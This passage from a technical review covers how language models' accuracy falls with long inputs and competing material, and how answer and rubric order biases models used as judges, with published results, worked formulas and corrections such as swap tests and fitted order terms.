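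More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second test at a fixed length. They kept all 46 keys and their updates but varied how many keys the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was close to 100% for two keys and below 5% for all 46. The researchers conclude that interference is independent of length, but the number of outdated values stayed the same throughout this test. The model succeeded with two keys even though each had at least 124 outdated values, so a large number of outdated values is not enough to cause failure.

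*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares this type of interference, in which earlier values disrupt the recall of later ones, with the reverse. Earlier values disrupted recall more in all 39 models, the opposite of the usual finding in people. At high loads, accuracy within a session tended to be either high or very low, so an average would describe few sessions. More than 97% of wrong answers contained no sign of uncertainty.

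### Ten thousand candidate documents

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* tested Gemini-3-flash on 400 web search questions with up to 10,000 short documents. The model had to name the document that answered each question, and only its first choice counted.

For each question, the full collection contained the right document and 24 close matches, chosen for their similarity to the question. Smaller collections kept all 400 right documents and added a random selection of the rest, so the collections differed in difficulty as well as length. The table's average number of close matches per question is calculated from this design. The last column shows results for a dense retriever, a conventional search model that turns each document into an embedding and compares it with the question.

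| Documents | Tokens | Close matches per question | Gemini-3-flash | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47,000 | 0.25 | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 1.5 | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 237,000 | 5 | 52.0% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 474,000 | 12 | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 948,000 | 24 | 16.2% | 20.2% |

Most of Gemini's decline probably reflects a harder choice between documents rather than context rot. Its error rate rose 17-fold, but the dense retriever's rose 18-fold, and the retriever processes each document separately, so a long context can't have caused its decline. Some of the close matches may answer their question, in which case choosing them would wrongly count as an error. The size of the decline also depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, the dense retriever's accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 79.5%.

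Length or dilution did seem to cause additional harm in BlockSearch, a small language model trained to retrieve from collections of 256 documents. It matched the dense retriever with 500 documents but scored only 0.2% with 10,000. In the attention heads that carried the retrieval signal, the attention mass on the right document fell from 0.82 to 0.002, so its odds against all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents explains a factor of 20. The remaining factor of 140 came from a smaller margin between the right document's attention score and the others' scores. The basic attention formula assumes that this margin is constant, so it would have greatly underestimated the drop.

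### Similar documents at a fixed length

Experiments that hold length fixed can show how much the similarity of added text matters. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models 270 questions about real reports, manuals and papers. They gave each model the right document alone or with two or four others. The added documents were either on the same topic but without the answer, or randomly chosen and of about the same length.

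| Model | Alone | 2 random | 2 similar | 4 random | 4 similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 74.8% | 70.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4% | 72.6% | 73.3% | 70.7% | 68.2% |

Four similar documents raised the error rate by a relative 24% in GPT-5 mini and Grok 4.3, but by only 3% in Gemini. With both group sizes combined, the difference between similar and random documents was statistically significant only for GPT-5 mini. The similar documents were also slightly longer, which could explain part of the difference. Each model answered each question once, so these small differences are uncertain. None of the three is among the strongest models of late 2026, but the results suggest that documents on the same topic only modestly reduce the accuracy of recent commercial models.

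The type of similarity matters too. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 300 records totalling about 20,000 tokens, only one of which answered the question. Both models were always correct when the other records were unrelated or described a different attribute in the same field. When the other records had the same format but described different people or things, accuracy fell to 88.9% for Claude and 96.7% for GPT-4.1. Accuracy did not fall further when the names were also similar, sharing a surname with the right one (100% for Claude and 98.3% for GPT-4.1). Only Claude's 11-point loss was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 points.

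Whether added material contradicts the right answer seems to predict the damage better than how similar the material is or how many items are added. In Yinuo Liu's experiment, contradictory statements caused nearly all of the loss, while statements about other things caused very little. Outdated values reduced many models' scores to zero, whereas documents on the same topic lowered recent models' scores by a few points. Material can also supply a rival answer without contradicting the right one, as when some models shown worked mathematics problems gave the answer to the wrong problem. The best predictor of damage may therefore be whether the added material offers an answer that the model could mistake for the right one. This ranking compares different tasks and models, since none of these experiments varied number, similarity and contradiction separately at a fixed length.

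### Whether the first few distractors do most of the harm

In most of these experiments, each additional distractor does less harm than the one before, but the first few do not always cause most of the loss. Gao and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They kept the input length fixed and gradually replaced filler, a repeated sentence, with hard passages on the question's topic. Each condition used 200 questions from each of four question sets. The table shows accuracy at 128,000 tokens, where 10% corresponds to roughly 100 hard passages. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracies.

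| Model and questions | No hard passages | 10% hard | 100% hard | Share of total loss in the first 10% | Error ratio, 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, Natural Questions | 55.5% | 29.0% | 23.0% | 82% | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 87.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 68.0% | 45.5% | 32.5% | 63% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, Natural Questions | 91.5% | 84.5% | 77.5% | 50% | 2.6 |
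| Qwen3-Next-80B, TriviaQA | 99.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 32% | 26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, PopQA | 98.0% | 94.0% | 80.0% | 22% | 10 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, HotpotQA | 90.0% | 76.0% | 69.0% | 67% | 3.1 |

In every row, more of the accuracy loss came in the first tenth than the 10% that a steady decline would produce. The loss was still less concentrated there than attention mass would suggest. With the margins measured in Llama-3.1-8B, the basic formula predicts that roughly 90% or more of the lost attention falls in the first tenth, but only 58% of that model's accuracy loss occurred there.

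The error ratios are fairly similar across models on Natural Questions but vary widely across question sets for Qwen3-Next-80B. Its ratio of 26 on TriviaQA is very uncertain because the model made only one error without hard passages. On the other question sets, the same replacement still multiplied its errors by between 2.6 and 10.

Results with fewer than a hundred passages varied. The first 1%, about ten passages, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions by only 1.5 points but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TriviaQA by 18 points. At 4,000 tokens, where 10% is about three passages, Llama-3.1-8B's score on Natural Questions did not drop. In Chroma's test, a single sentence written to resemble the answer lowered accuracy.

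The effect of hard passages also depends heavily on what they replace. Gao and colleagues tested Qwen3-Next-80B on HotpotQA using random Wikipedia passages as filler instead of a repeated sentence. At 128,000 tokens, the model scored 69.0% with only random passages added and 69.5% with only hard ones, so random passages lowered accuracy about as much as hard ones did. At 64,000 tokens, however, replacing random passages with hard ones still lowered the score by 10 points.

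Replacing most of the closely matching passages that lack the answer may help very little. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models with 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. Adding 19 closely matching passages to the one with the answer lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 52.5% to 24.5% for Phi-2 and from 51.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Replacing 15 of those 19 with weaker matches recovered only 6 points for Phi-2 and 4.5 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the gain for Qwen2.5-1.5B could be due to chance. The four remaining close matches may have caused most of the loss, or it may have come from having 19 extra passages of any kind.

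Gao and colleagues found a similar result when they shortened inputs from 131,000 tokens. Removing hard passages helped about as much as removing random ones until the input was down to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the remaining text.

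## Swap tests on models used as judges and raters

Developers use models as judges to rank chatbots, check new versions and supply training signals, since people are slower and more expensive. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The two answers are always competing material because they respond to the same question. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one answer and gives it a number, such as 8 out of 10. A rubric adds a description of each possible score, or a list of criteria that the judge scores separately. Most of these inputs are too short for context rot, but the order of the material can still change the verdict.

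Order effects matter for safety claims that rest on a model's verdicts. Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model's replies are less harmful than its predecessor's, and always puts the new model's reply second. A judge that favours the second reply will report an improvement even if the two models are equally harmful. The bias can also affect training, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists it among the weaknesses of methods that reward a model according to another model's rankings. Safety judges are sensitive to other irrelevant details too. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that four models changed some verdicts when the researchers reworded a policy without changing its meaning, and that the items affected were mostly different for each model.

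### Flip rate, direction and the order term

A swap test shows the judge the same two answers in both orders. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks a different answer after the swap. A judge that always picks whichever answer comes first has a flip rate of 100%. Among the flipped pairs, the bias is toward the position, first or second, that the judge chose more often. If the flips came from random errors, they would split about evenly between the two positions.

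A fitted order term combines size and direction in one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from paired comparisons, gives each competitor a score s. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use a version with an order term b for each judge:

probability that the judge prefers A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + a × b)))

Here a is +1 if A comes first and −1 if it comes second. The judge favours the first position if b is positive and the second if b is negative. The table shows the probabilities for b = 1.

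| Quality gap, s_A − s_B | A preferred when first | A preferred when second | A preferred with no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.993 | 0.953 | 0.982 |

In the middle row, the judge usually picks whichever of A and B comes first. The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of preferring A divided by the probability of preferring B, are 1.5 with A first and −0.5 with A second. Half their sum is the quality gap, 0.5, and half their difference is the order term, 1. Calculating either value requires both orders, because a quality gap of 1.5 with no order effect would also give a 0.82 probability of preferring A when A comes first.

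In this model, moving the better answer from the favoured position to the other multiplies the odds of a wrong verdict by e^(2b), or about 7.4 for b = 1, whatever the quality gap. SPAR-H also multiplies the odds of an error when three or more factors are adverse, so order bias would be a convenient multiplier if b were the same across judges and tasks.

### Early findings on judges

Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed in 2023 that swapping two answers can change a judge's verdict, and they proposed judging each pair in both orders. That year, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn conversations for comparing chatbots. They also found position bias, although strong judges agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons. Judges can have this bias and still usually agree with people because order has little effect on pairs with a clear winner.

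A later and larger study by Lin Shi and colleagues measured how consistent judges' verdicts were after a swap and which position the judges favoured. The results varied with the judge and the task. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, cite the study's finding that the gap in quality between the two answers significantly affects the bias, while the difference in length does not. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts more changed verdicts when the answers are close in quality, even if the order term is constant. A judge's flip rate therefore depends on the pairs tested as well as on the judge, so a rate measured on easy comparisons will be too low for close ones.

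### Three judges and the same summaries

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked three models to compare summaries of news articles from SummEval, a dataset that also contains human ratings. The models could declare a tie but had to reply with a single letter, so they wrote no reasoning. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

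The table shows the results for pairs where the verdict changed with the order. In the remaining cases, the judge apparently declared a tie in one order only. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted order terms and leave out ties.

| Judge | Changed verdicts | Favoured second place | Favoured first place | Order term b | Chance of picking the second of two equal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
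| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 87% | 0.1% | −4.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 83% | 8% | −1.1 | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 48% | 27% | −0.2 | 55% |

The study's main experiments use 1,000 pairs. If these counts come from the same set, Claude's verdict depended on the order for about nine pairs in ten. The corresponding odds multipliers, e^(2|b|), are about 12,000 for Claude, 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.6 for DeepSeek, so no single multiplier could represent all three judges, even on one task.

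DeepSeek's order term is small and uncertain, and the researchers consider the model effectively free of position bias. But its changed verdicts favoured the second summary 68 times and the first 38 times, a split that would be unlikely by chance if the pairs were independent. The fitting method may also understate large effects. In a simulation, it estimated one artificial judge's bias at 1.40, when the researchers had set it to 2.0 on their scale.

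The one-letter replies may have increased the bias. Li and colleagues found large gaps between option letters when some models had to answer multiple-choice questions immediately, so Claude's result doesn't show how it would judge after writing out its reasons. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also did badly on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real user prompts with human votes on the answers, where Cai and colleagues found it was one of the five most order-sensitive of 21 judges.

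### The apparent reversal in GPT-4o-mini

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini compared two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. Answer A won most of the trials on 21 questions (p = 0.024), which Yagubyan interprets as a bias towards the first position. A second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured A on 17 questions, a result compatible with chance.

However, GPT-4o-mini, the judge, always wrote answer A, and the larger GPT-4o wrote answer B. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If "A" in the results means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the shuffling should have largely cancelled out any position bias, and the 21 wins show that the judge preferred its own answers. If A came first every time, the result mixes the effects of position and authorship. The result would measure position bias alone only if "A" meant whichever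 answer came first in each trial. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

The other data don't settle the question. When the judges scored the answers separately, A averaged 9.3 out of 10 and B averaged 9.4, so A's wins probably don't reflect a large difference in quality. On many questions, GPT-4o-mini also gave the same verdict in nearly every trial, and a median of only 4% of trials departed from the majority. If the order was shuffled and the verdicts refer to the answers rather than their positions, order could not have mattered much on those questions.

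The SummEval result is better evidence because it comes from a proper swap test, in which GPT-4o-mini favoured the second position 273 times and the first position 27 times. There may still be a real reversal between the two studies, because they used different tasks, prompts and temperatures, and Yagubyan found that an equivalent prompt changed the winning answer in 5 of 20 cases. Testing this would require judging the same questions in both orders, with answers that neither judge had written.

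### Verdicts that change without a swap

Random variation can look like an order effect in a single swap test. If a judge has no position bias but chooses A with a probability of 0.62 each time, two independent verdicts will differ 47% of the time, even if the order stays the same. A bias that shifts the log-odds by 1 towards one position raises the flip rate to only 58%, but most of the changed verdicts then favour that position. The direction of the changed verdicts therefore distinguishes bias from noise better than the flip rate does.

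Repeating each order is another way to separate position bias from run-to-run noise. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had two judges compare answers to 80 prompts, with ten runs in each order. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts flipped between identical runs at rates of 6.2% in one order and 7.6% in the other, and Claude Haiku 4.5's at about 2.9% in both. A swap test on Gemini would therefore indicate position bias only if the flip rate were clearly above these levels.

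Repeating a comparison in the same order reduces noise but doesn't remove an order effect. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro compared videos edited by people with videos edited by AI, and it tended to prefer whichever came first. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time. When the researchers later compared the model's preferences with those of people, they always showed the human-edited video first and took the majority of three verdicts, which leaves any preference for the first video in place.

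Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict from 50 trials. On the harder questions, even 50 trials were not enough. The estimate applies to pairs of good answers that the judges scored almost equally, so it probably overstates the number needed for clearer comparisons.

### The same judges on easier and harder comparisons

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) ran swap tests on 16 judges, including several of the strongest models of early 2026. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set of comparisons. Some judges' flip rates rose much more than the median did between the two benchmarks, and others fell.

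| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% | 3.0 |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not given | not given | 0.58 |

Some of these changes would have occurred without a swap. The judges' average consistency across repeated runs was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, so random variation could account for a considerable part of a typical judge's flip rate, but it is too small to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate of 38%.

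A constant order term would raise the flip rate on harder comparisons if the judge saw smaller differences in quality. The falls for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't necessarily contradict this, because a set that is hard for weak judges may contain clear differences for strong ones. Either way, a developer estimating risk can't apply a flip rate from one benchmark to another, even for the same judge.

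### The order of scores and criteria in a rubric

A judge that scores one answer at a time still has to choose from a list of scores. Xu and colleagues tested ten orders of a rubric's five score descriptions, with each score appearing in each position twice. A judge that ignored position would therefore choose each position 20% of the time, however generous or strict it was. The table shows how often six open models chose the first and last positions when scoring SummEval summaries.

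| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias again depends on the judge. The effect of size also varies, as the larger gpt-oss model was less biased than the smaller one, while the larger Gemma model was more biased. The most biased models favoured the same position across all four datasets, but Gemma-3-12B favoured the last position here and the first on Vicuna-Bench, another set of chatbot questions. The researchers nevertheless describe each judge's direction as consistent across the datasets.

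A finer scoring scale did not reliably reduce bias. Gemma-3-27B's bias roughly doubled when the rubric had nine scores instead of five, and most judges had the least bias with three or five.

When a judge scored several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, in one reply, a criterion's position in the list also affected its score in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference in average score between the best and worst positions was 0.80 points on a five-point scale, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. Correcting for the order of the scores can therefore still leave a bias from the order of the criteria.

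Xu and colleagues then ranked four answers to each prompt by their scores, once using the ten arrangements and once using ten repeats of the usual order. The two rankings had different top answers on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these differences probably come from breaking ties. At a temperature of zero, a judge gives an answer nearly the same whole-number score each time the usual order is repeated, so several answers can tie for first place. Averaging over different orders usually separates them. Even for gpt-oss-120b, the least biased judge, the top answer differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

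### Strong judges and extended reasoning

The limited evidence on thinking mode shows that it does not always remove order effects. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning research design with a version containing a planted flaw. They often chose the original in one order but not in the other, and when their choices were inconsistent, they usually favoured one position. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible biases, although it was among the more capable models.

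In the order where Opus had chosen correctly, 92% of its explanations identified the planted flaw, so it did not seem to be guessing. It could evidently find most of these flaws, but its choice still depended partly on which design came first. When the original came second, several models also wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence.

The amount of reasoning had no consistent effect on rubric scores either. Xu and colleagues tested the two gpt-oss models at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On a set of human-written stories, gpt-oss-20b's position bias measure fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. Li and colleagues found that thinking mode made DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy more even across answer options, so reasoning can help some models on some tasks.

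Claude Opus 4.6's flip rate fell on the harder comparisons in *Reliability without Validity*, but the model showed clear bias on the research designs. A good result on a general benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a judge will be stable on a specialised task. None of the judges in these studies is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Using both orders

The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting a verdict if it stays the same after the swap and recording a tie otherwise. This doubles the number of model calls, and a strongly biased judge will return very few usable verdicts. If Claude-Haiku-4.5's changed verdicts on SummEval were all recorded as ties, about 90% of the comparisons would have no winner, more because of the judge's bias than because the summaries were equally good.

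Showing each pair once in a random order adds no calls and prevents a preference for one position from systematically helping either competitor, but it makes real differences harder to detect. With a quality gap of 1 and an order term of 2, a biased judge shown the answers in random order picks the better one 61% of the time, compared with 73% for an unbiased judge. The biased judge would need over four times as many comparisons to establish that the better answer wins more than half the time.

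Averaging the two orders has a similar drawback. Cai and colleagues show that the averaged probabilities generally don't fit a Bradley-Terry ranking. Suppose A is 1 point better than B, and B is 1 point better than C. With an order term of 2, averaging shrinks each of these gaps to 0.45 and the gap between A and C to 1.05, although the two smaller gaps add up to only 0.90. Averaging still ranks A, B and C correctly but distorts the distances between them.

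Rubrics need more arrangements than pairs do. The balanced design takes 10 calls for a five-score rubric and 18 for a nine-score one. Random orders worked about as well in Xu and colleagues' tests. For judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two thirds as much as using ten did, and using five improved it about 85% as much. Ratings from balanced orders agreed with human ratings significantly better than those from a repeated fixed order in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, with the clearest gains for strongly biased judges.

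Instructions take less compute but are less effective. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests telling the judge to ignore the order and to explain its reasoning in detail before giving a verdict. In the rubric experiment, an instruction to ignore the order reduced the spread of the position effect by only 1%, and step-by-step checking reduced it by 8%. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. Rewriting the list of scores as ordinary prose increased it by 21%. These prompt changes might work differently when a judge compares two answers.

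### Estimating and removing the order term

Statistical correction keeps a judge's verdicts and estimates how much the order of presentation affected them. Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, with every pair presented in both orders, and estimated the effect of order separately for each judge. The effect varied considerably in size, and some judges favoured the first position while others favoured the second. Applying the same correction to every judge would therefore make some of them more biased.

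The method doesn't require every pair in both orders. If a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three quality gaps cancel out when their log-odds are added together:

(s_A − s_B + b) + (s_B − s_C + b) + (s_C − s_A + b) = 3b

A set of comparisons with such loops can therefore reveal the order term without swapped pairs, but each probability must come from enough verdicts to be reliable.

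To test the correction, the researchers kept only 5% of the swapped comparisons from five order-sensitive judges, so nearly all pairs appeared in one order. They also added eight artificial judges that picked the first answer 90% of the time. Rankings that ignored order got worse at predicting human preferences, while the corrected rankings stayed stable on all three datasets.

The correction assumes that a judge's order term is the same for every pair. When the researchers let it vary between pairs in a simulation, the average error in the estimated terms rose from 0.039 to 0.114, still far below the error of 0.68 from assuming no order effect. They also left out ties, which made up 7% to 11% of the judgments, and excluded one further judge that called a tie more than half the time. The method would therefore miss the bias of a judge that calls ties more often in one order than in the other.

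A ranking corrected for answer order can still differ from what people prefer. Swapping answers and adding order terms don't remove a judge's preference for long answers or for its own style, because length and style stay the same when an answer changes position. Cai and colleagues therefore add a smaller set of human judgments, which costs more but can reveal such differences. On Chatbot Arena prompts in languages other than English, the judges' shared ranking did not match human preferences, even after correction for order. The mismatch largely disappeared when the researchers fitted the ranking to those prompts separately.

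## Benchmarks that score many models at many lengths

Controlled experiments change one feature of the input and usually test a handful of models. Benchmarks give many models the same set of tasks, so they can show how widely models differ and whether a pattern holds across tasks. Some repeat the tasks at several context lengths, from a few thousand tokens to a million, but the material added to lengthen the input usually also makes the task harder in other ways. A drop in score at longer lengths therefore combines context rot with the effects of more distractors, more items to process, or different questions.

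### RULER and effective context length

RULER, which Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to go beyond the needle test. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia), which introduces a Stanford leaderboard, describes RULER's 13 tasks in four categories: retrieval, following chains of references, aggregation and question answering. The user chooses a length and RULER generates inputs to fit. For the question-answering tasks, it adds distractor passages, so longer inputs also contain more competing material.

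Researchers of that period began to distinguish the context window from the "effective" context length, the longest input a model can handle well enough. This usefully corrected advertised window sizes, but the effective length depends on the score chosen as the pass mark. A model that scores 66 at 128,000 tokens and 54 at 256,000 has an effective length of 128,000 tokens if the pass mark is 60, and at least 256,000 if it is 50. A single length also doesn't show how fast the score falls on either side of the pass mark.

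*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's aggregation tasks because leading models' scores on them had little room left to improve.

### MRCR and GraphWalks

MRCR, short for multi-round co-reference resolution, is a harder needle test in which the planted items are nearly identical. The model reads a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for short texts and repeats one request, such as for a poem about tapirs, several times. At the end, the model must reproduce a specific one, such as the second tapir poem, with a given string of random characters in front of it. The eight-needle version repeats the request eight times, so a model that finds the poems but loses track of their order will often return the wrong one.

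MRCR keeps the number of identical requests at eight however long the conversation is. It therefore separates the effect of length from the effect of the number of easily confused passages better than RULER's question-answering tasks do, although the rest of the conversation may also contain similar material.

OpenAI's version of MRCR gives an answer zero if the random string is missing. Otherwise, as Mai and Attia explain, the score measures how similar the answer is to the right text. Even the wrong poem earns some credit for any text it shares with the right one. An average of 96% could mean that 4% of answers scored zero and the rest were perfect, or that many answers had small errors. ATLAS counts only exact matches, so its MRCR scores are not comparable with OpenAI's.

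GraphWalks, also from OpenAI, tests whether a model can follow links. The input is a long list of one-way connections between nodes, such as "A leads to B" and "B leads to C". The model must name all the nodes a certain number of steps from a starting node, or all those that lead directly to a given node. The score combines precision, the share of the listed nodes that are right, with recall, the share of the right nodes that the model listed:

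F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the right answer has ten nodes and the model lists eight of them plus two wrong ones, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. An average F1 of 0.8 could come from a model that never gives a completely correct answer, or from one that is perfect on 80% of questions and scores zero on the rest. Longer inputs contain larger graphs, so the model has more links to search.

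### The design of ATLAS

ATLAS, from Fudan University and the Chinese company Meituan, evaluates 26 models with 6,438 questions from nine existing or adapted tests. Seven of the tests run at lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to a million, though the code test starts at 32,000.

| Group | Ability | Test | What fills the longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Retrieval | MRCR, eight needles | More conversation |
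| Foundational | Aggregation | OOLong-Synth | More text with scattered facts |
| Foundational | Reasoning | GraphWalks | A larger graph |
| Application | Question answering | LOFT-Text Retrieval | More passages |
| Application | Learning from examples | HELMET-ICL | More labelled examples |
| Application | Code | LongCodeBench | More code |
| Application | Memory | AMemBench-ACU | More model-written conversation |

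The added material may sometimes help a model, such as when more labelled examples make the next one easier to classify. The other two tests use questions about realistic documents at their original lengths, and their scores form a third group.

To score a model on one test, Huang and colleagues plot its results against length, join the points with straight lines and take the average height of the curve. They calculate one score for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and another for lengths up to a million. Because each tested length is double the previous one, the interval from 512,000 to a million tokens covers half of the range. The results at those two lengths carry about 63% of the weight in the million-token score, while the result at 8,000 tokens carries only 0.4%.

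The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three group averages, which penalises a low score in any group. A model with group scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, whereas the ordinary average would be 70. Using the ordinary average instead barely changes the rankings.

The overall scores have a margin of error of about one to two points for most models. Results for one test at one length are much less certain, because most are based on about 100 questions. If a model answers half of them correctly, the 95% margin of error is about ten points.

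### Steady decline to 128,000 tokens, then a split

Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, most models' overall scores fall by about the same number of points each time the length doubles, as in Wang and Sun's experiment with outdated values. Huang and colleagues describe this pattern from their chart, where it appears as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic length axis, and don't fit a curve to it.

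Part of the early decline comes from the scoring formula. The average excludes the code test below 32,000 tokens, and some models do badly on that test. GPT-5.2 scores 41 on code and averages about 72 on the other application tests. Under the published formula, its overall score would drop about three points at 32,000 tokens even if its performance on every test stayed constant.

Beyond 128,000 tokens, some models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, continue to decline gradually, losing 5 to 15 points by a million tokens. Others drop abruptly, and tests that stopped at 128,000 tokens would not have revealed which ones. Between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, GLM-4.7 falls from 30.1 to 7.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 66.4 to 54.4. GLM-4.7 then declines only slightly, to 5.8 at a million tokens.

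Some of these cliffs probably occur where the input exceeds the model's context window. When that happens, ATLAS removes text from the middle until the rest fits. A model with a window of 256,000 tokens would read only about a quarter of an input of one million tokens. If the passage it needed was equally likely to be anywhere in the input, that passage would be missing about three quarters of the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that results beyond 128,000 tokens mix this overflow with real weakness, but they don't separate the two. A risk analyst should separate them, because the analyst can predict overflow from the size of the window but has to measure context rot.

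### Relative decay and error

ATLAS summarises each model's decline as its relative decay:

relative decay = (score up to 128,000 − score up to a million) ÷ score up to 128,000

Relative decay averages 24.3% across the 26 models and ranges from 8.5% to 60.5%. These figures understate the change at a million tokens because both scores include the shorter lengths, and the tests at original lengths contribute the same amount to each. GLM-4.7 has the highest relative decay, 60.5%, but its score is 81% lower at a million tokens than at 128,000.

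Relative decay also divides by the points a model earned, while an error ratio divides by the points it missed. The last column of the table gives an error ratio calculated from the published scores. It shows how much the results depend on which ratio is used, but it is not a true error multiplier because the overall score mixes several kinds of measurement. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 ran in thinking mode, and both DeepSeek models ran without it.

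| Model | Score up to 128,000 | Score up to a million | Relative decay | Ratio of missing points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.9 | 51.9 | 25.8% | 1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.6 | 8.5% | 1.29 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 13.9% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% | 1.42 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.3 | 47.1 | 26.8% | 1.48 |
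| Kimi K2.6 | 64.4 | 50.5 | 21.7% | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.6 | 28.5 | 37.5% | 1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.5 | 27.6 | 36.5% | 1.28 |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% | 1.40 |

DeepSeek-V3.2's relative decay is four times GPT-5.5's, but the two models' missing points grow by almost the same factor. DeepSeek already misses more than half of the points on shorter inputs, so that number can't double. GPT-5.2 does better than GLM-4.7 on relative decay but worse on the ratio of missing points. A user couldn't tell from either column alone which model is safer on a long input, because GPT-5.2 scores far higher than GLM-4.7 at both scopes.

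Counting the longer inputs also changes the rank of 20 of the 26 models, seven of them by two or more places. GPT-5.2 drops from fourth to eighth, Gemini 3 Flash rises from seventh to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.6 overtakes Gemini 3.1 Pro for first place. Huang and colleagues call this a substantial reshuffle, but the ranking based on lengths up to 128,000 tokens has a correlation of 0.976 with the full ranking. A developer choosing between these models could learn most of the order from shorter tests, but it is much harder to infer from them how much each model's performance falls on longer inputs.

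### Different declines within one model

Even a single length factor for each model would be too simple, because a model's scores on different tasks decline at different rates. GPT-5.2's retrieval score falls from 88.2 for lengths up to 128,000 tokens to 47.3 for lengths up to a million, and its question-answering score falls from 74.9 to 30.5. Its score for learning from examples stays near the maximum, at 98.0. Since the retrieval score up to a million tokens includes the shorter lengths, GPT-5.2 must have averaged about 42 on retrieval between 128,000 and a million.

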